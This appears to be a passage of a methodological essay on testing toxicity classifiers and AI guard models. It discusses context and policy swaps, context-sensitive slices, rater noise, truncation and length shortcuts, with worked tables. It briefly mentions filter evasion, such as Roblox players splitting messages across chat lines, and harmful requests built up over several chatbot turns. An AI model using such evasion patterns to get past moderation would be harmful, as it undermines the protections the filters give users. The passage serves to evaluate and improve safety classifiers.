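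Replacing real threads with random ones of about the same length can rule out extra text as the source of the whole gain in accuracy. It cannot show that the rest of the gain comes from interpreting the conversation, because real threads also differ from random ones in their hostility and their participants, and a classifier could exploit either difference. A classifier that does not react to random threads may still use context, since one that uses context well should disregard an irrelevant thread.

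Some existing datasets pair the same text with different contexts. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) draws on CASE-Bench, which contains 450 chatbot queries in 45 categories. Each query has one context meant to make it safe and one meant to make it unsafe, and 21 annotators judged each query in each context. *Useless but Safe?* leaves out four categories. In one, on crimes involving children, annotators called every query unsafe in both contexts, and in the other three the context did not significantly change their verdicts. A change of context meant to reverse the label may not reverse it, so testers should have people label the text in its new context before counting an unchanged prediction as a mistake.

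*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in 24 scenarios, where an update to the situation makes the previously safe action the wrong one. It compares guards that receive only the proposed action, including Llama Guard 4, with a language model that also receives the situation. A guard that receives only the action cannot tell the two situations apart, so if it gives the same verdict in both, it must be wrong in one.

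### Changing the rule and keeping the content

Swapping the context is easier when it is a written policy, because the tester can change a rule without making a conversation incoherent, and a precise rule determines the new label. Ordinary benchmarks seldom change the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that the developers of the Llama Guard family train and evaluate each model under a single policy.

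The most direct test is the benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard*, which has 2,000 cases that use 265 images. Each image appears with an average of 7.55 sets of rules, and 262 are acceptable under some sets but not others. For example, a rule for medical education might permit nudity that a rule for a family platform would block. Three AI models recorded what each image shows, such as a weapon or a medical setting, and a program applied the rules to the majority answers to produce the labels. People who labelled the cases without seeing these answers agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time.

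The benchmark's Policy Shift Score (PSS) counts pairs of cases with the same image and the same category of risk but opposite correct verdicts:

score for one group = pairs with both verdicts correct / all pairs in the group

PSS is the average over all groups. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice, so it scores zero however well it recognises risky images. The table gives F1 and PSS for some of the models, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark.

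| Model | F1 (%) | PSS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 handles about 14 times as many policy changes correctly. Passing or blocking images at random would get both verdicts right in a quarter of pairs, so GuardReasoner-VL-3B's score of 3.2% suggests that it nearly always repeats its verdict when the policy changes. But the benchmark also requires models to name the category of the violation, so some failures may be wrong categories rather than unchanged verdicts. PolicyShiftGuard-7B had the advantage of training on matched pairs of this kind, though with different images.

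Tests on text come close to this design but do not fully match it. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model on identical texts with opposite labels under contradictory policies, so that it could not succeed by learning a single idea of what is harmful. They required policies precise enough for different readers to reach the same verdicts, since a vague ban on "offensive" content would let the model fall back on common associations. On texts and policies held back from training, the model's F1 for hate speech was 91%, against 87% for GPT-4o. But F1 pools all the cases, including those with the same label under most policies, so it does not show how often the model correctly changed its verdict when the policy changed. Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, the company behind the model.

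*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small guard model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. Its training data pair the same text with different questions, but its test of adaptability keeps one question fixed and changes the text, for example from a description of physical violence to one of kidnapping. The model's F1 of 91.3% is good evidence that it can distinguish similar harms, but weaker evidence that it would change its answer about the same text if the question changed.

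*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 conversations, each judged under three policies. The simplest policy contains separate rules, the next adds exceptions and conditions that can reverse a rule's outcome, and the hardest restates such rules in invented terminology. A model has to name every violated rule and no others. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so in 38.6% of cases with separate rules but only 2.0% with exceptions and conditions. The policy with exceptions also has more rules, 29 on average instead of 16, which leaves more room for error. When the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already assembled, it scored 46.5% with separate rules and 42.3% with exceptions and conditions. It could apply most exceptions when given the relevant text, so its main difficulty was probably finding and combining the relevant rules.

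Swapping the policy can give misleading results if the tester counts changed verdicts without checking which ones should change. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two general-purpose language models to remove or allow posts, first without a policy and then with a more permissive or more restrictive one. Given a restrictive policy on medical misinformation, Llama 3.1 8B switched to removing only 10.2% of the posts it had first allowed, which they interpret as resistance to the policy. But they appear to have counted all the posts it first allowed as ones that should be removed, even though the policy permits claims with mainstream support.

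After Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a restrictive hate-speech policy, it removed 75.0% of the hateful posts and 79.2% of the offensive posts that it had originally allowed, but only 5.1% of those labelled neither hateful nor offensive. That last group made up 99 of the 127 posts, so the overall removal rate was 21.3%. They treat this low rate as a failure to override the model's earlier decisions, but the policy targets slurs and offensive content, so leaving harmless posts up looks like the right response.

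Testers should also change the wording of a policy without changing its meaning, to see how many verdicts move for no good reason. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did both with four language models that judge the behaviour of AI agents. They ran identical prompts three times to measure random variation, then subtracted it:

excess changes = share of verdicts changed by the rewrite − share changed by a rerun

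Rewrites that three annotators certified as equivalent changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this random variation. Moving from a strict to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, which seems too harsh given these figures. The judges clearly responded to the policy, but a change of a few percent after a policy swap could be due to wording alone.

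### The objection that swapped contexts are unnatural

A fall in accuracy when a random thread replaces the real one is weak evidence that the classifier had been using the real thread. Random threads can create exchanges that people wouldn't write, such as "Do it tonight" in reply to a message about a bus timetable, and this incoherence could cause errors in a classifier that handles ordinary conversations well. O'Connor and Andreas found that unfamiliar input caused much of the drop in performance when they deleted words at test time. Results on random threads may therefore be a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour on a real forum.

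The objection is weaker against edited contexts, because an editor can write a plausible conversation and ask someone else to check it. Testers can also look for cases where people have posted the same short reply in different threads. Policy changes are natural, since platforms revise their rules and the makers of configurable guard models advertise that their models can follow new ones.

Even natural swaps do not show how much a classifier benefits from context in normal use, because by design they overrepresent cases where context matters. Suppose context reverses the label of 1% of a platform's messages. A classifier that gets 75% of those right, and is as accurate as a blind model on the rest, will be at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than the blind model overall. An ablation on ordinary traffic might miss a gain that small, while a swap test would show that the classifier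 can use context when it matters.

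## Slices of cases whose correct label depends on context

A context-sensitive case is one whose correct label depends on whether the annotator considers the context. An overall score mixes these cases with a much larger number of others. If a tester divides a test set into slices that don't overlap and together cover every case, then

overall gain in accuracy = sum over all slices of (share of cases in the slice × gain in the slice)

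Suppose the correct label depends on context in 52 of 1,000 test cases (5.2%), and a classifier without the context gets all 52 wrong. With the context, it gets 26 of them right and does equally well on the other 948 cases. Accuracy rises by 50 points in the context-sensitive slice but by only 2.6 points overall. If the extra text also causes 26 new mistakes among the other 948 cases, fewer than 3% of them, the overall gain is zero.

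The formula works for any measure that is an average over cases, such as accuracy or average error. It also works for recall if each slice's share is calculated from the harmful cases only. It does not work for F1, or for AUROC, which also compares harmful cases in one slice with harmless cases in another.

### How often context changes the label

Researchers usually find context-sensitive cases by collecting labels for the same targets with and without context and selecting the targets whose labels differ. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did this with their separate sample of 250 Wikipedia comments. Three crowd workers who saw the context and three who did not judged each comment. The labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labeled toxic only in context and four only out of context.

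The group with context labelled 16 comments toxic, nine of which the group without context had labelled non-toxic. A classifier that reproduced the out-of-context labels would be 94.8% accurate but would catch only seven of the 16 toxic comments, a recall of 44%. If context helped it catch half of the nine it missed, recall would rise by 28 points. The counts are very small, but they show that context-sensitive cases can be common among harmful comments even when they are rare overall. A tester concerned about missed harm should calculate the share of context-sensitive cases both among all comments and among harmful ones.

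The rate was higher in Menini and colleagues' tweets. In their reanalysis, Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that context changed 12% of the labels, and that 81% of the changes were towards non-toxic. One of the three researchers judged the reason for each change. Context was needed in 55% of them, and in another 21% the out-of-context label was a mistake. The rest were the mistaken and arbitrary in-context labels mentioned earlier. That makes about 6.6% of all the tweets context-sensitive (55% of 12%), though a second reader might have sorted them differently.

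Xenos and colleagues had the largest sample, and drew their 10,000 posts from a public collection called Civil Comments. About ten raters had already judged each post without context, and five new raters judged it after reading the parent post. For each post p, the toxicity score s is the share of raters who called it toxic, and the difference between the two scores is

δ(p) = s_out-of-context(p) − s_in-context(p)

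A positive δ means that raters found the post less toxic in context. One post asks whether "the gas guy" should be able to refuse to serve a gay man. Of the raters who saw only this post, 60% called it toxic. None of the raters with context did, because the parent post had argued that baking a cake for a customer is different from selling petrol, and the reply was testing that argument. The post's δ is therefore 0.6.

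| Source of the targets | Context shown | Labels changed | Direction of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Wikipedia comments | Parent comment and discussion title | 5.2% | 69% towards toxic |
| Menini and colleagues' tweets | Up to five earlier tweets | 12% | 81% towards non-toxic |
| 10,000 Civil Comments posts | Parent post | 5.3% | Mostly towards non-toxic |

The direction in the last row comes from the toxicity scores, which fell for 24.3% of the posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier Wikipedia study, but in that study context had the opposite effect and made more comments look toxic.

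The disagreement might reflect a real difference between Wikipedia editors and people who post in forums, or it might come from the raters. In the Wikipedia study, the workers with context had to say whether the parent was more or less toxic than the target. This question was meant to make them read the parent, but it may also have made them more alert to toxicity. In the Civil Comments study, the in-context raters were recruited later than the out-of-context raters. If the later recruits were more lenient, δ would tend to be positive even for posts that context does not affect. Asking some of them to label the posts without their parents would show how much of the difference is due to leniency.

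### Perspective's error as δ grows

Xenos and colleagues used δ to test whether context helps a classifier more on context-sensitive posts. For each threshold t, they took the posts with |δ| ≥ t. This slice contains every post at t = 0 and shrinks as t rises, leaving the posts on which the two groups of raters differed most. They ran Perspective on each post alone and again with the parent joined to it, then calculated the mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between Perspective's score and the in-context toxicity score.

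Adding the parent post made no visible difference across all posts, but it clearly reduced the error in the slices with a threshold of 0.2 or more. Xenos and colleagues conclude that context may visibly help only on sufficiently context-sensitive posts, which fits the arithmetic above.

But the smaller error does not show that Perspective used the parent to interpret the reply. Most of the changes in this dataset are downward, so any added text that lowers Perspective's scores could produce the same benefit. Take seven posts, in roughly the same ratio of downward to upward changes as the data. Five have an out-of-context score of 0.6 and an in-context score of 0.2, and the other two have these scores reversed. Perspective learned from out-of-context labels, so suppose it reproduces the out-of-context scores exactly and is off by 0.4 on every post. Now add some text that lowers all its scores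 by 0.1, regardless of content:

| | Error without the added text | Error with the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Five posts that look less toxic in context | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Two posts that look more toxic in context | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average of all seven | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The average error falls even though the added text carries no information about any of the posts. Most posts in the full dataset have a toxicity score of zero from both groups. Perspective probably scores many of these near zero already, so the added text could not lower their scores much, and the overall error would hardly change. Uninformative text could therefore reduce error in the sensitive slices with no visible effect over all posts, just as real use of context could.

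A harmless parent might well lower the score, because it makes the offensive words a smaller part of the text. Perspective's input limit could also matter. Parents in this dataset averaged 68.8 words and targets 56.5. At about six characters per word, an average parent would take up more than 400 of the 501 characters that Perspective scores. If the parent came first, Perspective would have scored only the opening words of many targets. Xenos and colleagues do not state the order, and the research behind the 501-character figure dates from 2023, so the limit may not have applied to their experiment.

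One check that needs no new runs is to divide the sensitive slice by the sign of δ. A classifier that interprets the parent correctly should have a smaller error both on posts that look less toxic in context and on posts that look more toxic. Text that merely lowers every score would reduce the error on the first group and increase it on the second, as in the table. However, a classifier that only blends the toxicity of the post and its parent could also pass if hostile parents tend to precede posts that look more toxic in context.

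Settling the question requires running the earlier random-thread control within the slice, using random parents that match the real ones in both toxicity and length. Xenos and colleagues tried long and short artificial parents, both toxic and harmless, but report only that the error still increased for context-sensitive posts. They don't report whether the artificial parents reduced the error as much as the real ones.

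Little time remains to run this control on Perspective before it shuts down. Perspective has accepted no new access requests since February 2026, so only researchers who already have access could run it. They would also be testing a different model from the one in the 2021 experiment. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, and the changes could be large. In one case described by Hartmann and colleagues, a later version changed the labels of about 10,000 prompts in a well-known set from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

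Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 77 datasets, including Civil Comments, from runs between May and August 2026. These scores appear to be for each post alone, so the archive would preserve the comparison's scores without context, but not those with real or random parents. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend downloadable models with clearly recorded versions, which would also let others repeat the control later.

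### Chance disagreement between raters

Two small groups of raters will often disagree about a post even if context makes no difference to it. Imagine a post that 20% of all potential raters would call toxic, whether or not they had read the parent. Its true δ is zero, but the measured δ depends on who happens to be among the ten raters without context and the five with it. Its standard deviation is

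SD(δ) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 5) = √0.048 ≈ 0.22

The threshold of 0.2 is less than one standard deviation, so posts like this one will often cross it by chance. The exact binomial probability is 49%. If a dataset contained 1,000 such posts and 400 that context really changes by more than the threshold, the slice would include about 490 posts that crossed by chance and at most 400 that context really changes. More than half of the "context-sensitive" posts would be there by chance.

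Posts that nobody finds toxic, which make up most of Civil Comments, never enter the slice in this way. But posts that raters rarely disagree about can. If only 5% of potential raters would call a post toxic, there is a 21% chance that its measured |δ| will be at least 0.2.

Reducing the scores to toxic or non-toxic does not remove the noise. With three raters per group, as in the 250-comment study, a comment that 20% of people find toxic has a 19% chance of getting different majority labels from the two groups. Seventy such comments would produce about 13 changes even if context had no effect. Chance probably does not account for all of the changes, because it is as likely to lower the number of toxic labels as to raise it, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in toxicity, from 4.4% to 6.4% of comments, when workers saw the context. Still, some of the 13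 comments may not be context-sensitive. The two groups had only 19 and 23 people, so a few unusually strict workers could also have affected the results.

Noise affects the measured error as well as the membership of the slice. A perfect classifier that returns 0.2 for every post with a true toxicity rate of 20% will still seem to make errors, because the scores from five raters will vary among 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. The table shows this classifier's expected error as the threshold on |δ| rises, again assuming ten raters out of context, five in context and no effect of context.

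| Posts included | Mean absolute error of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|
| All | 0.13 |
| \|δ\| ≥ 0.2 | 0.19 |
| \|δ\| ≥ 0.4 | 0.29 |

The error rises because a high threshold selects posts whose raters gave unusual verdicts by chance, and the tester then scores the classifier against some of those verdicts. Perspective's error also rose with the threshold, with and without the parent. Xenos and colleagues think this is probably because Perspective was trained on labels from people who had not seen the context. That explanation is plausible, but some of the rise would have happened with any classifier.

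Noise alone does not explain why adding the parent reduced Perspective's error. If anything, it probably made the reduction look smaller, because it filled the slice with posts for which the parent made no difference.

Testers can avoid the inflated error by choosing the slice with one set of raters and scoring the classifier with another. For example, a tester could collect ten ratings with context and ten without for every post, then use five of each to compute δ and choose the slice. The other five in-context ratings serve as the correct answer. If a post entered the slice because of chance error in the first set of ratings, the second set is no more likely than usual to contain the same error, so the perfect classifier's expected error returns to 0.13 at every threshold.

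The held-back ratings can also show how much of the apparent effect of context in the slice is real. The tester recalculates δ from them, reverses the sign for posts whose first δ was negative, and takes the average. If the average was 0.4 in the ratings used to choose the slice but is only 0.1 in the held-back ratings, about three-quarters of the apparent effect was chance.

This procedure does not remove the accidental posts, which still dilute any gain. Removing most of them takes more raters. With 50 raters in each group, the standard deviation in the example above falls from 0.22 to 0.08, and a δ of 0.2 is unlikely to arise by chance. That is expensive for 10,000 posts, but a tester could start with a few raters per post and add more only for the posts that pass the first threshold. Xenos and colleagues' dataset has too few raters per post to split after the fact, since dividing five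 in-context raters would leave groups of two and three.

### Building a test set with more context-sensitive cases

If only one post in twenty is context-sensitive, a tester has to label thousands of posts to find a few hundred useful ones. Xenos and colleagues tried to reduce this labeling by training a version of BERT to predict δ from the target post alone. Adding the parent post did not help in preliminary trials, perhaps because a reply such as "NO!!" obviously depends on something that came before it. The model separated context-sensitive posts from others with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for a simpler model based on word frequencies.

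They then ran the predictor on the roughly two million posts in Civil Comments, leaving out the 10,000 they had already used. New raters labelled the 250 posts with the highest predicted sensitivity and 250 random posts, this time with the parent post visible. Of the high-scoring posts, 99 (39.6%) counted as context-sensitive, compared with 43 (17.2%) of the random ones. At these rates, finding 400 context-sensitive posts would require labelling about 1,010 high-scoring posts or 2,330 random ones.

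The rate of 17.2% in a random sample is more than three times the 5.3% reported for changes in the toxic/non-toxic label because the definition is looser. It counts a post as context-sensitive if δ is larger than the sum of the standard errors of the post's two toxicity scores. This adjusts for noise, but not enough. If two of ten raters call a post toxic without context and none of five do with context, the standard error of the second score is zero because the five agree, and the post counts as context-sensitive. In the earlier example, where the toxicity rate is 20% in both conditions, the chance of getting at least two toxic verdicts without context and none with context is 20%.

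Selecting posts by predicted sensitivity also avoids the inflated error that comes from using the same ratings to select posts and to score a classifier. The predictions do not use the new raters' verdicts, so the selection is not biased towards posts on which those raters happened to be unusual. The tester can avoid the inflated error by scoring a classifier on all 250 selected posts, but it returns if the tester narrows the set to the 99 posts whose new ratings show a large δ.

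Because the predictor reads only the target post, it will also tend to miss posts that seem innocent until someone reads the thread. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of "Great argument!", which is hard to judge without the parent comment, where the writer calls another person "inherently stupid". As written, the rule for counting a post as context-sensitive also requires a positive δ, which excludes every post that context makes more toxic. A test set built this way may be a poor test of whether a classifier can catch veiled abuse. A tester could partly fix this by training a separate predictor for posts that become more toxic in context and drawing cases from both predictors.

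*Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021) suggests that moderators could also use such predictors to decide when to read the parent post. Missing the innocent-looking replies would be a serious weakness for that use, because moderators would have no prompt to check the parent post.

The main drawback of enrichment is that overall results no longer describe ordinary traffic. The table gives invented accuracies for a classifier that context helps greatly on context-sensitive cases and hurts slightly on the others. It then combines them for an enriched test set, where 40% of cases are context-sensitive, and for ordinary traffic, where 5.2% are.

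| | Context-sensitive cases (%) | Other cases (%) | Enriched test set (%) | Ordinary traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With context | 70 | 90 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| Without context | 20 | 91 | 62.6 | 87.3 |
| Gain in points | +50 | −1 | +19.4 | +1.7 |

The last two columns show results for the same classifier. If a company advertised the 19.4-point gain, that figure would reflect its choice of test cases as much as its product. The calculation for ordinary traffic weights the accuracy in each slice of the enriched test by that slice's share of real messages.

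This kind of reweighting assumes that the cases in each enriched slice resemble the corresponding cases in ordinary traffic, which may not be true. A predictor like the one above finds posts whose dependence on context is easy to recognise, and a classifier may handle those better than other context-dependent posts. The predictor also selects some posts that look context-sensitive but aren't, and these are probably harder to classify than a typical harmless post.

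A safer method is to sample messages from the whole range of predicted sensitivity and record each one's chance of selection. Suppose a platform has 100,000 messages. The tester labels 500 of the 10,000 with the highest predicted sensitivity and 500 of the remaining 90,000. When calculating overall accuracy, the tester weights each case by the number of messages it represents, which is 20 in the first group and 180 in the second. The weighted result estimates accuracy on ordinary traffic even if the predictor is poor, because every message had a known chance of selection.

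With the same weights, each of the 250 posts that Xenos and colleagues selected would represent only itself, while each of the 250 random posts would represent about 8,000 posts. An estimate for ordinary traffic would therefore depend almost entirely on the random sample, although taking only the very top of the ranking is a good way to find context-sensitive posts for a separate slice.

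## Accuracy by input length, with and without context

Splitting results by message length takes much less work than finding context-sensitive cases. It is worth trying because short messages usually contain little evidence of their own. "Do it tonight" could refer to cleaning a kitchen or committing a crime, while a 200-word reply will often make its subject and tone clear. If short messages depend more on their context, a classifier that uses context should gain the most from it on those messages.

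This argument assumes that the correct label depends on context more often for short messages than for long ones, and that the classifier uses context about equally well at both lengths. The first assumption has exceptions in both directions. A one-word slur is hateful in almost any thread, so context adds little. Xenos and colleagues list a reply of about 120 words, roughly twice the average post length in their data, that cites a dictionary to argue against gay marriage. None of the raters who saw only the reply called it toxic, but 60% of those who also read the parent post did. Long sarcastic replies can also depend on context, because several paragraphs of praise may seem sincere until the reader learns what they are praising.

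A few exceptions don't refute a claim about averages. A tester who has labels assigned with and without context can check the claim by counting how many differ. If context changes the label of 8% of short messages and 2% of long ones, the first assumption holds for that test set. Anyone could do this count on the 10,000 posts from Xenos and colleagues, although chance disagreement between raters would inflate both percentages.

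Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million chat lines from four games on the platform. They found that some players evade the filter by splitting a message over several lines, so that each line contains little evidence on its own. Other short lines are ordinary questions that become worrying in context. "What address" is harmless in a game about houses, but it appeared in a conversation that moved towards a meeting in person. However, chat contains many greetings and one-word reactions that are harmless in nearly any conversation, so the shortest messages might need context less often than slightly longer ones.

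### Length of the target, the context and the whole input

Context is expected to help more when the target is short, so slicing accuracy by the length of the whole input can hide the effect. A five-word reply to a 120-word post and a 120-word reply to a five-word post both make 125-word inputs, but only the first has a short target.

Removing the context also shortens the whole input. The five-word reply would move from a slice of long inputs to a slice of short ones, so each slice would no longer contain the same cases in both runs. To avoid this, the tester should assign each case to a slice by the length of its target and use the same slices for both runs.

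Breaking accuracy down by context length also tests whether more context helps more. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, give some reason to doubt that it does. They asked four language models which side a tweet takes on an issue, and added various kinds of context to the prompt. On one dataset, a short description of the issue raised macro F1 by an average of 5.1 points, while ten other tweets by the same author made no difference. On a dataset about company mergers, the description raised macro F1 by 3.5 points and the ten tweets lowered it by 3.2. On a third dataset, about Covid-19, the ten tweets raised it by 4.5 points. Beck and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble distinguishing useful context from irrelevant context. They did not test moderation, but long threads also mix relevant and irrelevant messages.

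The unit of length matters too. Word counts are easy to interpret, but a model's input limit is usually in tokens, and an unusual spelling may take several tokens. Three turns of conversation might contain 15 words or 1,500, and a count of turns may or may not include the chatbot's replies. A guard model's input also includes the instructions and the policy, so if these take up 600 tokens, even a one-word message produces an input of more than 600 tokens.

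In some tests, the target and context can't be separated. Kaushik and colleagues had people and language models judge blocks of 50 chat lines, because the same line can be harmless or unsafe depending on the lines around it. They chose 50 lines to preserve the conversation while keeping inputs manageable, partly because models tend to make less use of the middle of long inputs. Each label applies to a whole block, so the block is the target. Every target therefore has the same number of lines, and the test cannot show how much the surrounding lines improve accuracy on a single short line.

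### How truncation removes the context

Many classifiers have a maximum input length, and the software may cut off anything beyond it without warning. Which text it removes depends on the order of the texts and on which end it cuts. The table assumes a 512-token limit, as in standard versions of BERT, and a 300-token context. In both arrangements, the software cuts the end of the input.

| Length of target (tokens) | Target first: context kept | Context first: target kept |
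|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 of 300 | 100 of 100 |
| 400 | 112 of 300 | 212 of 400 |
| 600 | 0 of 300 | 212 of 600 |

If the target comes first and has 600 tokens, the classifier receives the same input with and without the context, so its prediction cannot change. A tester might then find that context improves accuracy on short messages but not on the longest ones. The argument for length slices predicts the same pattern, but here the software would have produced it by deleting the context. If the context comes first, adding it pushes out most of a long target, and accuracy on long messages may fall even if the context is useful.

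To detect this, a tester can record how many tokens of the target and the context remain after truncation, and report results separately for the cases that fit completely. A reliance of exactly zero among the longest messages is a warning sign, especially if the classifier changes some of its predictions on shorter ones.

*Narratives to Numbers* (2025) tests classifiers of news articles for research on economic policy uncertainty and reports results separately for articles that fit within the input limit and those that exceed it. With a limit of 256 tokens, F1 was 0.81 for the 54 articles that fit and 0.68 for the 986 that didn't. With limits of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, the gap was between two and five points. *Narratives to Numbers* interprets the smaller gap as a sign that longer limits recover useful information, but notes that long articles also differ in content from short ones. Raising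 the limit also moves many articles into the group that fits, so the gaps at different limits compare different sets of articles. Scoring the same 986 articles at every limit would better test whether the text beyond the limit contained useful information.

### A grid of length and access to context

Testers often report only the overall gain from context. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) trained classifiers on English and Danish comments with and without the parent comment. Their best model had an average F1 of 82% with the parent and 81.6% without it. This small gain is surprising because one of the three tasks was to judge whether a reply agrees with its parent, and the parent should be very useful for that. The average could reflect small gains everywhere, or larger gains on some tasks and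 lengths offset by losses on others.

Measuring accuracy on short and long messages, with and without context, gives four results instead of two. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 short and 1,000 long messages, and the tester runs the classifier on all of them twice, once with context and once without.

| | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Gain in points |
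|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 78% | 84% | 100 | 40 | +6 |
| Long messages | 87% | 88% | 45 | 35 | +1 |

Context considerably improved the classifier's accuracy on short messages. The gap between short and long messages was nine points without context and four points with it (84% on short messages and 88% on long ones). A tester who ran the classifier only with context might wrongly conclude that it makes little use of context, because it does worse on the messages that should need context most. High accuracy on short messages would be just as hard to interpret from that test alone, since those messages might only have been easy to judge.

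Even a classifier that never receives context may be more accurate at one input length than another. AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, may be such a classifier. In a test in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), it blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless messages. The researchers conclude that AutoMod is not aware of the conversation. This is plausible, but the harmless messages would give even a context-aware filter little reason to classify a hateful message differently. If the conclusion is right, any difference in AutoMod's accuracy between short and long messages comes from the messages themselves.

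Whether a model is more accurate on long or short messages can also depend on the class of message. *Large Language Models' Accuracy in Emulating Human Experts' Evaluation of Public Sentiments* (2025) compared GPT-3.5's labels for social media messages about heated tobacco products with those of human experts. Accuracy was 61.2% on long-form messages and 57.0% on short-form ones. Among messages for or against the products, the model was also more accurate on long-form ones, but among neutral messages it scored 46.1% on long-form and 50.7% on short-form ones. A test set with more neutral messages might therefore have shown higher overall accuracy on short-form messages.

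The grid avoids part of this problem because it compares each group of messages with itself. The difference in gains is the gain on short messages minus the gain on long ones:

(84 − 78) − (88 − 87) = 5 points

The classifier also relied on context more for short messages, since adding it changed 14% of predictions on those and 8% on long ones. If the difference in accuracy gains is larger than sampling error can explain, the tester can conclude that context improved accuracy more on the short messages in this test set, but not that their length was the reason.

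### Other reasons for a larger gain on short messages

Without context, the classifier in the example made 220 errors on short messages and 130 on long ones, so it had more room to improve on the short ones. On short messages, context fixed 100 of the 220 errors (45%) and introduced 40 errors among the 780 correct predictions (5.1%), for a gain of six points. At the same rates, it would have fixed about 59 errors on long messages and introduced about 45, for a gain of 1.4 points, compared with an actual gain of one point. Context therefore worked at nearly the same rate for both lengths, and the difference in starting accuracy accounts for about 4.6 of the five points separating the two gains.

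This does not necessarily count against the argument for length slices. If the classifier made more errors on short messages because they contained too little evidence, we should expect the lower starting accuracy if the argument is right. But it might have made those errors because the short messages contained more slang. To investigate, the tester can check how many of the 100 fixed errors are context-sensitive cases. If most are not, the added text probably helped in some other way.

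The classifier may handle very short inputs badly because it was trained on longer ones, so that any added text helps. Running the earlier random-thread test separately on short and long messages would check this.

Topic and source can also vary with length. Most of the 7,388 comment pairs that Dencker and colleagues used are tweets, which were limited to 140 and later 280 characters for most of the period. About 500 pairs come from Reddit, where comments can be much longer and where the original collectors had looked for hateful communities and keywords. The longest comments would probably include a large share of the Reddit material. Context might help less there because the comments are openly hateful, and a tester could easily mistake this for an effect of length. Testers can correct for such differences statistically if they have recorded them.

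Poor labels can make a gain look smaller than it is. Suppose there are two possible labels and annotators choose the wrong one for a random share e of the cases. A classifier whose true accuracy is a will then appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The measured gain is therefore the true gain multiplied by (1 − 2e). If context really adds six points at both lengths, but 5% of short messages and 25% of long messages are labeled wrongly, the tester will measure gains of 5.4 and 3.0 points. The 2.4-point difference would come entirely from labeling errors. Long messages might have more of these errors if annotators skim them.

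The news classifiers in *Narratives to Numbers* show a similar pattern. Replacing a simple word-counting model with a larger one that could read 2,048 tokens reduced the error rate from 38.1% to 18.1% on articles where the human auditors were certain of their verdict, but only from 42.4% to 37.0% where they were uncertain. The uncertain articles may also have been harder to classify, so noisy labels are probably not the whole explanation. A tester who has several annotators' verdicts for each message should compare how often they agree on short and long messages before interpreting a difference in gains.

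### When length gives away the label

A length shortcut is a link between input length and label that lets a classifier score well by tracking length. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes an extreme case in CoSafe, a set of 1,800 chatbot conversations. The 750 positive conversations, in which a user works towards a harmful request step by step, all have three user turns, while the 1,050 negative ones all have one. A program that ranks the conversations by number of user turns, without reading any of the text, therefore places every positive one above every negative one and gets an AUROC of 1.0.

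This shortcut can easily look like context use. A classifier can use the number of turns when it receives the whole conversation, but not when it receives only the last message. An ablation could therefore show a large gain from context even if the classifier had learned only to count turns.

Length slices cannot separate the two explanations on CoSafe. Mishra and colleagues tried three:

| User turns | Positive conversations | Negative conversations | AUROC |
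|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 1,050 | Undefined |
| 3–5 | 750 | 0 | Undefined |
| More than 5 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

AUROC can't be computed within any slice because it compares positive with negative cases, and no slice has both. Accuracy can be computed in the two slices that contain conversations, but a program that always gives the same answer could score 100% on either one.

Many of the negative conversations are direct attacks in a single message. They are harmful, but they count as negative because the harm does not build up over several turns. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the full transcripts, had an AUROC of only 0.659. It may have scored badly because it correctly recognised the direct attacks as harmful, which counted as an error on this test.

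In Mishra and colleagues' own detector, a measure of meaning can end up measuring conversation length. Part of the detector's score is drift, which uses embeddings to measure how far the conversation has moved from its opening. A one-turn conversation cannot drift, so drift alone also gets an AUROC of 1.0 on CoSafe. The full score, which combines drift with two other signals, reached 0.9999.

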